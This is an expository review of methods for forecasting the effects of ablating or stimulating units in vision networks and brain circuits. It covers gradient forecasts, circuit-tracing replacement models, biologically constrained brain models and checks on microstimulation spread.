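The most direct way to predict an intervention's effect is to try the same intervention on different pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their units were the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, the researchers set one channel at a time to zero, measured how much accuracy fell on the training pictures, and ranked the channels by that drop. They then removed the top-ranked channels together and measured accuracy on pictures not used in the ranking.

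For ski resorts, the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy here measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

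The weighting makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63 of every 100 ski resorts, 64.0% means about 28, and 53.5% means about 7. On average across scenes, removing the top 20 channels for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

These results are strong evidence that the ranking carries over to new pictures, since a ranking that reflected accidents of the training set would have picked channels that matter little elsewhere. But Bau and colleagues removed channels in sets and report the totals. A few important channels could cause most of the damage from removing a set of 20, so the totals don't show how well the ranking predicted the effect of removing the twelfth channel alone. Plotting the loss from removing each channel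 on the training pictures against the loss on the new ones would have taken little extra work and provided a complete set of per-unit predictions.

Joseph and colleagues also used separate pictures to select and test a set of features in CLIP. A word written on a picture, such as "tiger" across a photograph of something else, can easily make CLIP misclassify it. The researchers looked for features that were more active on pictures with added words, adjusted their selection criteria on one set of pictures, and then set the 495 selected features, about 1% of the total, to zero on others. Accuracy on three collections of pictures with added words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points.

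The same method worked less well at removing the influence of hair colour on CLIP's judgements of gender. In the best layers, accuracy on the group that CLIP handled worst rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. All the percentages for this group are multiples of 1/180, so if the group contains 180 pictures, the gain is six pictures. Because these layers were picked as the best of twelve, the gain is probably a slight overestimate.

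A forecast of this kind can be very accurate, but it explains nothing about the unit because it uses only the effect itself. It also takes no less computation than the experiment. Ranking 512 channels requires running the network 512 times on every training picture, and doing the same for 49,152 features takes a great deal of computation.

### The first-order forecast

A gradient gives a forecast for every unit at once. It measures how steeply the output rises or falls as each unit's activity changes slightly, and the same calculation that trains networks produces it in a single backward pass. Let *Y* be the output of interest, such as the score for "ski resort". The first-order forecast for any intervention is:

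ΔY ≈ Σ (dY/du) · Δu

Each dY/du is the slope, or gradient, of the output with respect to one activity, and Δu is the change that the intervention makes to that activity. The sum covers every activity the intervention changes, which for a convolutional channel means every position in its map. The researcher runs the picture through the network once, runs the backward pass to get the slopes, multiplies each slope by its Δu and adds the products. Averaging the results over many pictures gives the forecast for the unit. For zero ablation, Δu is −u, so the forecast is minus the activity times the gradient.

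For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the formula becomes (f_j′ − f_j) times the slope of the output along d_j. One backward pass per picture is therefore enough to predict the effect of ablating each of the 49,152 features.

The forecast assumes that the slope stays the same all the way, and a ReLU can break that assumption. In this small invented network, two units feed one output:

Y = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 5)

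In picture A, u₁ is 4 and u₂ is 3, so *Y* is 2 and both slopes are 1. In picture B, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 2. Their sum is below 5, so *Y* is 0 and both slopes are 0.

| Picture | Intervention | Forecast ΔY | Actual ΔY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower u₁ by 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | Set u₁ to 0 | −4 | −2 |
| A | Set u₁ and u₂ to 0 | −7 | −2 |
| B | Raise u₁ by 4 | 0 | +2 |

The forecast is exact for the small step. For the ablations in picture A it is too large, because the output reaches zero halfway and can't fall further. In picture B it misses the effect entirely, because the output is on the flat part of the ReLU until the push lifts it off. The flat part can also make an experiment miss a real connection. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), steering a feature in the wrong direction pushed the output into the flat part, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

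Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activity. Melander and colleagues use ten points. If only u₁ moves from 4 to 0 in picture A, the slope is 1 for the first half of the change and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the forecast is −2, which is correct. But the usual version moves all the units together and divides the output among them. With a baseline of zero, it assigns 1.14 to u₁ and 0.86 to u₂, which sum to the output of 2. Removing either unit alone lowers the output by the full 2, so these contributions share out credit fairly but do not forecast the effects of single ablations.

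A real network has thousands of such bends, and whether their errors cancel has to be tested. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, tested this in networks trained on ImageNet, because they wanted to shrink networks by removing unimportant filters. They imagined a gate after each filter that multiplies its output by 1. Setting the gate to 0 removes the filter, so the predicted change in the network's loss is minus the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. They squared this prediction and compared it with the squared change from actually removing filters, and found a rank correlation above 0.93.

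This test compares a forecast for each unit with the outcome, and the correlation is far higher than any that Morcos and colleagues found between selectivity and damage. But squaring removes the sign, so a filter whose removal would help the network gets the same score as one whose removal would do equal harm. The loss also covers every class, so a forecast of it can't be used to tell whether the network will stop recognising ski resorts or bedrooms.

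In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also tested whether forecasts got the direction of an effect right, though in four language models. They ablated single autoencoder features and compared the change in the correct answer's probability with two forecasts. One was the gradient forecast for that prompt. The other came from a probe, a straight line fitted to the answer's probability against the feature's activity on ordinary prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient forecast had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%.

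The probe does worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues count a forecast of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last word of the prompt, so it can't detect the many features that are active only at earlier words. A better probe would still lose, but by a smaller margin. Guo and colleagues also give a more general reason to distrust forecasts based only on recordings. Ordinary inputs move a network's activity only in some directions. Two networks could respond identically along all of those directions but differently along the one the intervention uses, and recordings made on ordinary inputs couldn't distinguish them.

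In their steering experiments, the gradient forecast nearly matched the measured effect for steps of a quarter of a feature's normal variation. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activity, the forecast had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, it was off by more than half its own size for most features. The gradient was also the best method for choosing a feature, ranking the one with the largest effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons at the middle step size. A statistical ranking from recordings did so three times and the probe once.

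No study of autoencoder features in a vision network appears to have made the same comparison. The evidence from vision networks concerns sets of units, such as the 64 neurons that Singh and Krishna chose by attribution and repaired. There is some reason to expect the method to carry over, because CLIP's vision transformer has the same kinds of layers as a language model, and Joseph and colleagues found 3 to 14 times as many active features per patch in it as GPT-2 has per word. Removing one of several hundred active features may be a small enough change for the slopes to stay roughly constant, but setting a feature to 150 is probably too large a change.

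The experiment would take little compute. Joseph and colleagues have already steered 12,000 features. Repeating this at ordinary strengths, with a backward pass for each picture, would give a forecast and an outcome for every feature.

### A simplified copy of the network

A gradient predicts that a unit matters but doesn't show why. To find out why, researchers can build a replacement network, in which simpler parts stand in for some of the original ones, and use it to predict what will happen in the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known version, for an 18-layer language model. They replaced the layers that process each word separately (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) with transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it takes an MLP's input and imitates the MLP's output instead of rebuilding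 its own input. Each transcoder in their network contributes to the outputs of the MLP it replaces and all later MLPs.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the transcoders until their outputs are close to those of the MLPs they replace.
2. Run one input and record which features are active. Keep the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original network.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this as A = a · w, where *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one.
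4. Follow the strongest contributions to predict what removing or boosting a feature will do.
5. Set that feature to the chosen value in the original network and compare the result with the prediction.

For example, if a "fire" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to an "anger" feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. If the "anger" feature has a connection of 2 to the answer "angry", removing "fire" should lower the score for "angry" by 3 through this route. The "anger" feature itself should fall by 1.5, which a researcher can check separately. If the final score changes as predicted but the "anger" feature does not, that would count against the explanation.

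Step 5 is essential because agreement on undisturbed inputs can be automatic. According to Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a full replacement uses the transcoders' outputs as they are, while a local replacement adds back the transcoders' errors on a given input. A local replacement therefore reproduces the original network's output on that input no matter how poor its features are. The contributions also describe only features that are already active, so, like the gradient in picture B, they can't predict that an ablation will switch on an inactive feature.

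A replacement may also produce the right output through different steps from the original network's. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* studied a toy model whose workings were known and found that cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The behaviour still matches, but a prediction of what happens when a unit in the middle of the chain is disturbed could be badly wrong.

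*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar method to vision transformers, and *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features through an image generator. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of predictions in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They wanted to know how a network recognises an icon for something abstract. An icon for "angry" might show only a red face and flames.

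Ding and colleagues trained transcoders with 49,152 features for every layer of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures alone. They traced contributions separately for each icon. The icons came in three groups (icons without the word, icons that mostly spell it out, and mixtures of the two), and each group covered 100 concepts with ten icons per concept. To rank features, they started with a credit of 1 at the answer and passed it backwards, dividing it among the features that raised the score in proportion to their contributions. If "fire" contributes 3 and "pink" contributes 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. A feature that contributes −2 receives nothing.

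They then disturbed the highest-ranked paths by adding random noise to the features on them. The correct answer became less probable as they disturbed paths that carried more of the credit. With fairly strong noise on features that carried half the credit, the probability of the correct answer fell about sevenfold. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. That control is a weaker test if the random features were inactive on the icon, and about 98% of the features are inactive at any one patch.

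In a second test, they kept the traced features and removed the rest. Restoring only the most active 3% to 4% of the other features brought the score almost back to normal. When they kept a random set of the same size instead of the traced features, restoring all the other features did not bring the score back to that level.

Together these tests are good evidence that the tracing finds features CLIP relies on, but they don't establish how well it predicts the effect of any single feature. Ding and colleagues disturbed features in groups, and a feature's credit is a share, not a predicted change in score. Because the method discards negative contributions, it also can't identify features whose removal would make "angry" more likely. The tracing step calculates a signed contribution for every connection, and these could be used to forecast the effect of removing each feature. To test those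 forecasts, the researchers would have to remove features one at a time and compare each change in score with its forecast.

### Descriptions as forecasts

A written description of a unit also implies a prediction. If a channel represents trees, removing it should affect trees but not buildings. Bau and colleagues tested such predictions in an image generator, where the effects are visible in the picture.

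They first labeled each unit automatically. For each unit, they marked the parts of the generated pictures where its activity was in its top 1%. A separate network marked where each of many concepts appeared, such as trees, doors or windows. A concept's score is the area where the two sets of marks overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and the unit's label is the concept with the highest score. The score measures tuning, so a forecast from the label is a forecast from a verbal description of the unit's tuning.

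In a network that generates outdoor church scenes, removing the 20 units that scored highest for trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The tree label was enough to predict correctly what would change but not by how much, so a reduction of 10% or 90% would have been equally consistent with it.

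Switching units on exposed a more serious gap in what a unit's description can predict. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units that scored highest for doors and raised each one to the threshold of its top 1% of activations at a chosen place in the picture. A door appeared readily on a building, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in a tree or in the sky. Because the effect of these "door" units depended on what the rest of the network was drawing there, a usable forecast would have to specify the surroundings as well as the unit.

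Researchers usually describe an autoencoder feature by looking at example pictures that activate it. Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a bird that CLIP had identified as a blue jay, looked at other pictures that strongly activated a feature found there, and concluded that the feature stood for blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature of DINOv2 at every patch of a beach scene. A classifier that labels each part of the picture then identified the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels hardly changed.

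In both cases the researchers formed a hypothesis before intervening, which most studies of features do not do. But they predicted only that the blue jay or the sand would disappear, not what would replace it. They judged the replacements sensible after seeing them, and would probably have accepted several other birds. They also found their examples by exploring the features interactively, and they do not report how often a description failed. The results show that some descriptions predict the effect of an intervention, but not what share of the 24,576 features have such descriptions.

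*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a language-model study, describes each of ten features by the person's name it responds to. If these descriptions are right, ablating a feature should weaken that name and no other. On average, ablation lowered the preferred name's lead over its rival by 0.67, compared with a usual lead of 3.71, and had almost no effect on prompts about other names. The descriptions were right about which name would be affected, but a reader who took "the feature for this name" literally would have expected a much larger loss. The model still chose the right name 98% of the time when fifteen such features were removed at once.

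Descriptions could also be used to make per-unit predictions for vision networks. For each of several hundred randomly chosen features, someone who had seen only the feature's description would write down which class would lose the most accuracy if that feature were disturbed, and roughly how much. Zhou and colleagues used a classifier to make similar forecasts from selectivity scores. No one appears to have published such forecasts based on written descriptions of autoencoder features in a vision network.

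## Why a model that fits normal activity can fail under intervention

A replacement network can match the original network's outputs on ordinary images and still predict the wrong effect when a researcher disturbs a feature. Models of the brain have the same weakness, because circuits with different connections can produce identical activity when left undisturbed.

### Two circuits with the same activity

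*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can fit normal activity and still fail under intervention, using the example of two brain areas, A and B, that are always either both active or both silent. Two different circuits can produce this activity. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input switches on A, and A switches on B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own outside input, and each switches on the other.

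Suppose the feedforward circuit's input arrives on half the trials. The recurrent circuit behaves identically if each of its two inputs arrives independently on 29.3% of trials. The chance that neither arrives is then 0.707 × 0.707, or 50%, so both areas are again active on half the trials.

| | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Both areas active | 50% | 50% |
| Both areas silent | 50% | 50% |
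| Only one area active | 0% | 0% |
| A active while B is silenced | 50% | 29.3% |

The first three rows would agree no matter how many trials a researcher recorded. Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits because A loses half its sources of input in the recurrent circuit but none in the feedforward one.

Unrecorded neurons make the problem worse. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that keep a running total of an input. One is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself. The other passes the signal along a chain of neuron groups, each of which holds it only briefly. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a simple model to each set of recordings. Both models fitted very well, and both contained a line attractor.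 In the model of the chain, the slowest pattern of activity took more than 64 times as long to fade as the next slowest, but the chain itself has no such slow pattern. If an experimenter briefly excited the last group in the chain, the effect would soon fade, but the model would probably predict a lasting one.

Qian and colleagues also calculate that, in a linear network driven by random noise, a long enough recording of every neuron would reveal the connections exactly. Normal activity can therefore contain the causal information under favourable conditions, and neurons grown in a dish may meet those conditions. In a study related to *Towards model-based design of causal manipulations of brain circuits*, researchers stimulated cultured neurons one site at a time and found that short recordings of spontaneous activity predicted the spatial pattern of the responses. Cultured neurons receive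 no sensory input, so they lack the outside inputs that make the two circuits in the table indistinguishable.

### A better fit and a worse forecast

Sourmpis and colleagues tested how much this matters when researchers fit networks to recordings. They built two circuits of 500 simulated spiking neurons each, one feedforward and one recurrent, and adjusted them until every neuron had almost the same average activity in both. Each circuit responded on about half the trials. They fitted networks to 1,000 undisturbed trials from each circuit, then tested the networks on 1,000 more undisturbed trials and on trials in which they excited or silenced area B.

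One network was generic, and any of its neurons could excite or inhibit any other. The second had four biological constraints. Each neuron's outgoing connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, a penalty kept connections between areas sparse, and the neurons produced discrete spikes. The researchers also removed the constraints one at a time. The loss in this table measures how far a network's activity in area A was from the real circuit's, so lower is better.

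| Network | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, disturbed | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without fixed signs | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

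The generic network fitted undisturbed trials slightly better, probably because it was more flexible and easier to train, but it was much worse on disturbed ones. Some of the individual losses are very uncertain (one is 1.15 ± 1.07), but the difference across both circuits is clear (p = 0.0003). This failure was almost undetectable from the undisturbed losses, because removing the fixed signs hardly changed them but raised the disturbed loss more than threefold in one circuit and nearly eightfold in the other.

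The networks' forecasts of how often the circuit would respond differed just as much. Averaged over all the disturbances, the generic network's error in the change of response rate was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. When the researchers silenced B, the generic network responded on every trial, but the real response rate did not change in the feedforward circuit and fell by only 3 points in the recurrent one. A forecast of no change would therefore have been nearly perfect for silencing, and the constrained network did well largely because it did not predict an effect that wasn't there.

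Similarly, networks with and without topography fitted recordings from visual cortex about equally well, but a model with a random layout reproduced only one of five published intervention results. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) reports a related problem in models of mouse visual cortex that had different architectures but were trained on the same recordings. The models' accuracy in predicting neural activity was informative but did not fully describe their internal representations.

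### Why some constraints helped

The fixed signs and local inhibition helped most, which Sourmpis and colleagues attribute to how the disturbance works. To silence an area with light, experimenters usually excite its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. In a network without fixed signs, some units representing inhibitory neurons may have learned excitatory connections, so simulated light can excite the area. Without local inhibition, the inhibitory neurons in B may suppress A directly, which real ones rarely do. The two constraints ensure that the light's immediate effect is correct, because recordings of undisturbed activity contain too little information for a network to learn that effect reliably.

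Spikes made no significant difference, perhaps because the simulated light affected a whole population for 40 milliseconds. Precise spike times might matter more for a brief pulse to a few neurons. The results for sparse connections were inconsistent. Removing the sparsity penalty seemed to do great harm in the feedforward circuit, though the margin of error was ±1.42, and it did no harm in the recurrent circuit.

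A constraint is therefore most useful if it describes what the intervention acts on. For microstimulation, it would describe which neurons lie near the electrode and which fibres pass it. The topographic networks represent which neurons are nearby but leave out the passing fibres.

Knowing which connections exist is a stronger constraint. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish with known wiring. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched moving patterns. The best unrestricted program predicted activity better than standard forecasting methods on familiar motion patterns, but failed on a pattern the researchers had left out. When they gave the search the existing connections, without their signs or strengths, it found programs that handled the new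 pattern and closely matched the true signs and strengths. The new pattern changed only the input, so it did not test interventions on the circuit. The researchers also compared how the programs and the true circuit responded to a brief internal push, and the restricted search did well on that too.

### The same test in mice

Sourmpis and colleagues repeated their comparison using recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch to a whisker. They modelled six areas of cortex with 250 neurons each. In other experiments, researchers had silenced each area with light at different stages of the task and measured how often the mice licked. The generic network again fitted undisturbed trials better, with a loss of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the constrained network. But its predictions of how silencing would change the lick rate were off by 21 percentage points on average,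 compared with 16 for the constrained network.

This advantage is much smaller than in the simulated circuits, and some of it may come from the choice of settings. The researchers picked the strength of simulated light that let their model best reproduce the recorded licking, so they did not fix every setting before seeing the results. The reported p-value of 0.014 comes from comparing three to six training runs of each network, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it might not hold in other mice. The constrained network accurately predicted the effect of silencing three of the six areas and underestimated the effect for the other three.

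These forecasts also concern whole areas, so they don't test how well the model ranks individual neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues used gradients to choose individual neurons, but only in simulation. They applied the first-order forecast to the size of a simulated mouse's jaw movements. Exciting the 20 neurons with the highest gradients increased the movement, and exciting the 20 with the lowest reduced it. They then simulated an experiment in which one network chose the neurons and a second, constrained network stood in for the mouse. Both networks were fitted to the same mouse recordings, so they shared most of the assumptions that could be wrong about a real mouse.

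Testing the method in an animal would require a new model as well as new stimulation. The current model combines neurons recorded in different sessions from 18 mice into one network, so no single mouse has all the neurons that the gradients rank.

### Training on interventions

Another remedy is to include the effects of interventions in the training data. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, did this for male fruit flies courting females. A fly's visual system connects to its central brain through a bottleneck of neurons of distinct types. The researchers genetically silenced one type, or occasionally two, in each of 23 groups of males. They filmed 459 pairs of flies, including 75 with an unaltered male.

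Their network has a matching bottleneck of 23 units. It takes the last 10 frames of what the male saw, about 300 milliseconds, and predicts his movement and song. The method, knockout training, works as follows:

1. Assign each unit in the bottleneck to one group of silenced flies. The initial choice is arbitrary because the units have not yet learned anything.
2. For each training example, check which neurons the male lacked.
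3. Set the corresponding unit to zero, or leave all the units on if the male was unaltered.
4. Adjust the network to predict what that male did.

Suppose only one type of neuron signals the female's size, and males use her size to decide how fast to walk. Males without those neurons would then walk at a speed unrelated to her size. If another unit in the network also signalled size, the network would predict these males' speed badly, so training moves the information about size into the unit that is turned off when the network models them.

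The network predicted how average behaviour differed among the 23 groups, and did so better than the same network trained without knockouts or with random units switched off. Those two controls are not demanding on this measure, because they had no information about which flies had silenced neurons and could predict differences between groups only from what the males saw.

A comparison with neural recordings is more convincing. Cowley and colleagues measured the responses of five types of neuron to a moving image of a female and compared each with its assigned unit. After correction for noise, the units explained about 35% of the variance, more than the units in either control network did, although the network had learned only from behaviour. A weighted mixture of all 23 units, fitted to the recordings, explained about 65%, so individual units only partly match their assigned neuron types.

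Neither result shows that the network can predict the effect of an intervention missing from its training data. The test data were new three-second stretches of film, but they came from the same 23 groups of flies as the training data. Leaving a whole group out of training would not work for a cell type silenced only in that group, because no other data link that type to a unit.

Silencing combinations of cell types would be a fairer test, and the existing data appear to allow it. The researchers silenced LC10a and LC10d separately in some flies and together in others, and they gave the group with both silenced its own unit in the network. If they instead trained the network without that group, they could switch off the LC10a and LC10d units together and compare the network's prediction with what those flies did.

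The study's main biological conclusion also depends on combinations. Switching off one unit usually had little effect on how well the network predicted normal behaviour, and most units contributed to several behaviours. Cowley and colleagues conclude that many types of neuron guide courtship together. They support this with a wiring diagram in which 55.6% of the downstream cell types receive input from at least two of the types they studied, though the diagram is of a female's brain. The researchers silenced combinations only in the network, where they held units at their average activity instead of setting them to zero as they had in training. The forecasts therefore involve both new combinations of silenced units and a new way of silencing them, and experiments on flies have tested neither.

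### What this means for a simplified copy

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that matching a system's outputs can never establish its internal structure. Knowledge of that structure has to come from the data, the architecture or the interpretation of the results. Cowley and colleagues supplied it through the data, and Sourmpis and colleagues through the architecture. A simplified copy of a vision network also needs one of these sources, even if it matches the network's outputs perfectly on ordinary images.

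*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. In a network, two units, A and B, turn on whenever the input is on, and the output is on if either unit is on. A copy that contains only A gives the right output for every input. But it wrongly predicts that ablating A will turn the original network's output off, because B keeps that output on.

Something similar happens in language models. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares large models with smaller ones trained to imitate them. When the researchers disrupted the attention heads that detect numerals, performance at continuing a number sequence fell by 33% in the large model and 88% in the smaller one. The large model's performance fell less because it spreads the work over more heads. A forecast based on the smaller model would therefore have been more than twice the actual loss.

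The replacement networks from circuit tracing should be less vulnerable than these imitators, because their transcoders learn to match activity inside the network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how closely replacement networks match CLIP. Their transcoders typically reproduced 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. CLIP correctly classified 80.4% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was the same after they replaced the MLPs in the last five layers, but fell to 68.9% when they replaced those in all twelve layers.

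Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. In one setting, a partial replacement raised accuracy on another set of pictures from 61.7% to 63.2%, so it must have answered differently from CLIP on at least 1.5% of them. Those differences are errors if the replacement is meant to copy CLIP, even though accuracy improved.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also ablated parts of the copy. Its final layer adds up a contribution from each layer, and removing the largest one lowered accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 80.5% to 74.9%. This shows which contributions the copy depends on, but it doesn't test what would happen in CLIP, because CLIP's own final MLP has no separate contribution from each layer to remove. In *DifFRACT*, replacing all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders left the composition of its pictures intact and changed mainly the fine details. The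 researchers conclude that their transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits, but similar pictures alone can't establish that.

To assess how well one language model copies another, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) separately measures whether the two models give the same answers, whether the same parts of the input drive those answers, and whether their internal mechanisms agree. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to make the mechanisms agree by training a small language model to match particular attention heads in a larger one. It then compares how much the matched heads matter by replacing their activity.

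For a vision network, researchers could also train the copy on interventions. They would ablate half of the original's features, one at a time, and train the copy to reproduce both normal activity and the activity after each ablation. They would then use the copy to predict the effects of ablating the other half. Cowley and colleagues could not hold out neuron types this way, because only silencing linked a type to a unit. A transcoder feature already corresponds to a direction in the original network, so researchers can ablate it there whether or not the copy was trained on that ablation.

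## Checking that the intervention did what was intended

A prediction can fail even when the model is right, because the actual intervention may differ from the simulated one. Electrical current may have reached neurons other than the intended ones, or an ablation may have produced activity that the later layers had never received before. Researchers have to rule out such faults before concluding that the model is wrong.

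### How far the effect spreads

The formula that Mehrer and colleagues used raises the activity of every unit near the electrode, and a stronger current extends this effect to units farther away. Neuroscientists disagree about whether real pulses work like this. As Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues (2022) recount in *Stoney vs Histed*, Stoney and colleagues proposed in 1968 that a stronger current activates cells in a larger volume. Histed and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the volume stays the same and a stronger current activates more of the cells inside it. Using an optical method to see which neurons fired, they had found sparse, scattered active cells, some millimetres from the electrode even at low currents.

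These views predict different results when an experimenter raises the current. Suppose λ, which sets how far the effect spreads, starts at 0.5 mm on a large, evenly filled sheet, and the experimenter raises the current until the pulse adds twice as much total activity. On Stoney's view, the extra activity comes from a larger λ. On Histed's, it comes from denser activation with the same λ. The amounts below are in arbitrary units.

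| | Before | After (Stoney) | After (Histed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.5 mm | 0.71 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Total added activity | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Added more than 1 mm away | 41 | 117 | 81 |
| Share more than 1 mm away | 41% | 59% | 41% |

If the site sits in a patch of similar neurons 1 mm in radius, Stoney's view predicts that a stronger current will dilute the patch's influence. Histed's view predicts a stronger signal from the same mixture of neurons, and so a larger bias. The loss of bias at high current in MT fits Stoney's view better.

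Kumaravelu and colleagues tried to reconcile Stoney's and Histed's accounts with a detailed simulation of a column of cortex. At every current, the pulse mainly triggered impulses in axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and these impulses travelled backwards to the cell bodies. The pulse never activated a cell body directly. As the current increased, impulses started across a larger region, as Stoney's view requires, but the active cell bodies became denser within a region of about the same size, as Histed had suggested.

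Mehrer and colleagues cite all three papers in support of their formula, but a λ that grows with current follows Stoney. To follow the simulation instead, they would keep λ fixed and have each pulse activate a random subset of the nearby units, with a larger subset at higher currents. The two versions would give similar forecasts in the middle of a large patch. Near a border, their forecasts would diverge as the current rose, because only the version with a growing λ would reach further into the neighbouring patch.

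In the simulations of *Computational modeling of direct neuronal recruitment*, the spread of activation also depended on the type of cell. Pulses activated interneurons, most of which inhibit their neighbours, densely around the electrode. The pulses activated pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells, sparsely and up to several millimetres away. If this is right, a pulse could inhibit part of the patch that the experimenter meant to excite while exciting cells well outside it, which no choice of λ in the formula would reproduce.

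Recordings from awake monkeys also suggest that microstimulation affects neurons over a wide area. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, sent single pulses of 5 to 50 microamps through electrodes in the motor cortex of three macaques. The pulses evoked spikes in neurons throughout the array. Mehrer and colleagues used 50 microamps, the top of that range, but they stimulated IT, which may respond differently from motor cortex.

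If two electrodes with different tuning have the same effect on behaviour, that is a sign that the stimulation has spread. An experimenter can also test whether the animal can tell the two electrodes apart. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* compares the overlap between the neurons activated at two sites in rodent touch cortex with how well the animals can distinguish stimulation at those sites.

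Recording from the surrounding neurons is more direct. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) offer a way to score the result in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They used slight changes to pictures, rather than electrical current, to push the activity of about ten recorded sites in monkey IT in a chosen direction. They then split each measured change into the intended effect, which lies along that direction, and the side effect, which lies at right angles to it.

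Across four experiments, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal responses. On single pictures it was 153% larger than the side effect, so the side effect was about 1.1 standard deviations. Averaging over pictures cancelled some of the side effects and left about 0.55. As in the stimulation experiments on choices, the network used to design the pictures was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size. But Gaziv and colleagues measured the neurons directly, so they could see that part of the shortfall from the predicted size had already arisen in IT, before any decision.

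A network intervention can't leak into neighbouring units, because the researcher changes only the values of the chosen units, but it can affect unintended features when one unit carries several. If a channel responds to centipedes, trucks and bridges, ablating it to test centipedes also removes information about trucks. Feature directions from a sparse autoencoder reduce this problem but can't remove it. Stevens and colleagues' autoencoders have 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, where at most 768 directions can all be at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 along one also moves the layer's activity by 1.5 along the other.

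The sign of this fault is a change in answers that were not predicted to change. A researcher can record every class's score before and after the intervention, then separate intended from unintended changes, as Gaziv and colleagues did for neurons.

### States that no picture produces

Pictures change many units together, while an intervention changes one or a few. Suppose the activities of a "face" unit and an "eye" unit have a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary pictures. The table gives each unit's activity in standard deviations from its average. The last column gives the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account.

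| | Face unit | Eye unit | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face picture | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Same picture, eye unit lowered | +1 | −1 | 4.5 |

Neither value in the second row is unusual for its unit, but the combination is, because the network almost never detects a face without detecting eyes. If the two activities follow a normal distribution, only about one picture in 22,000 would produce a combination at least this extreme. Checking only that each unit stays within its usual range would therefore miss the problem.

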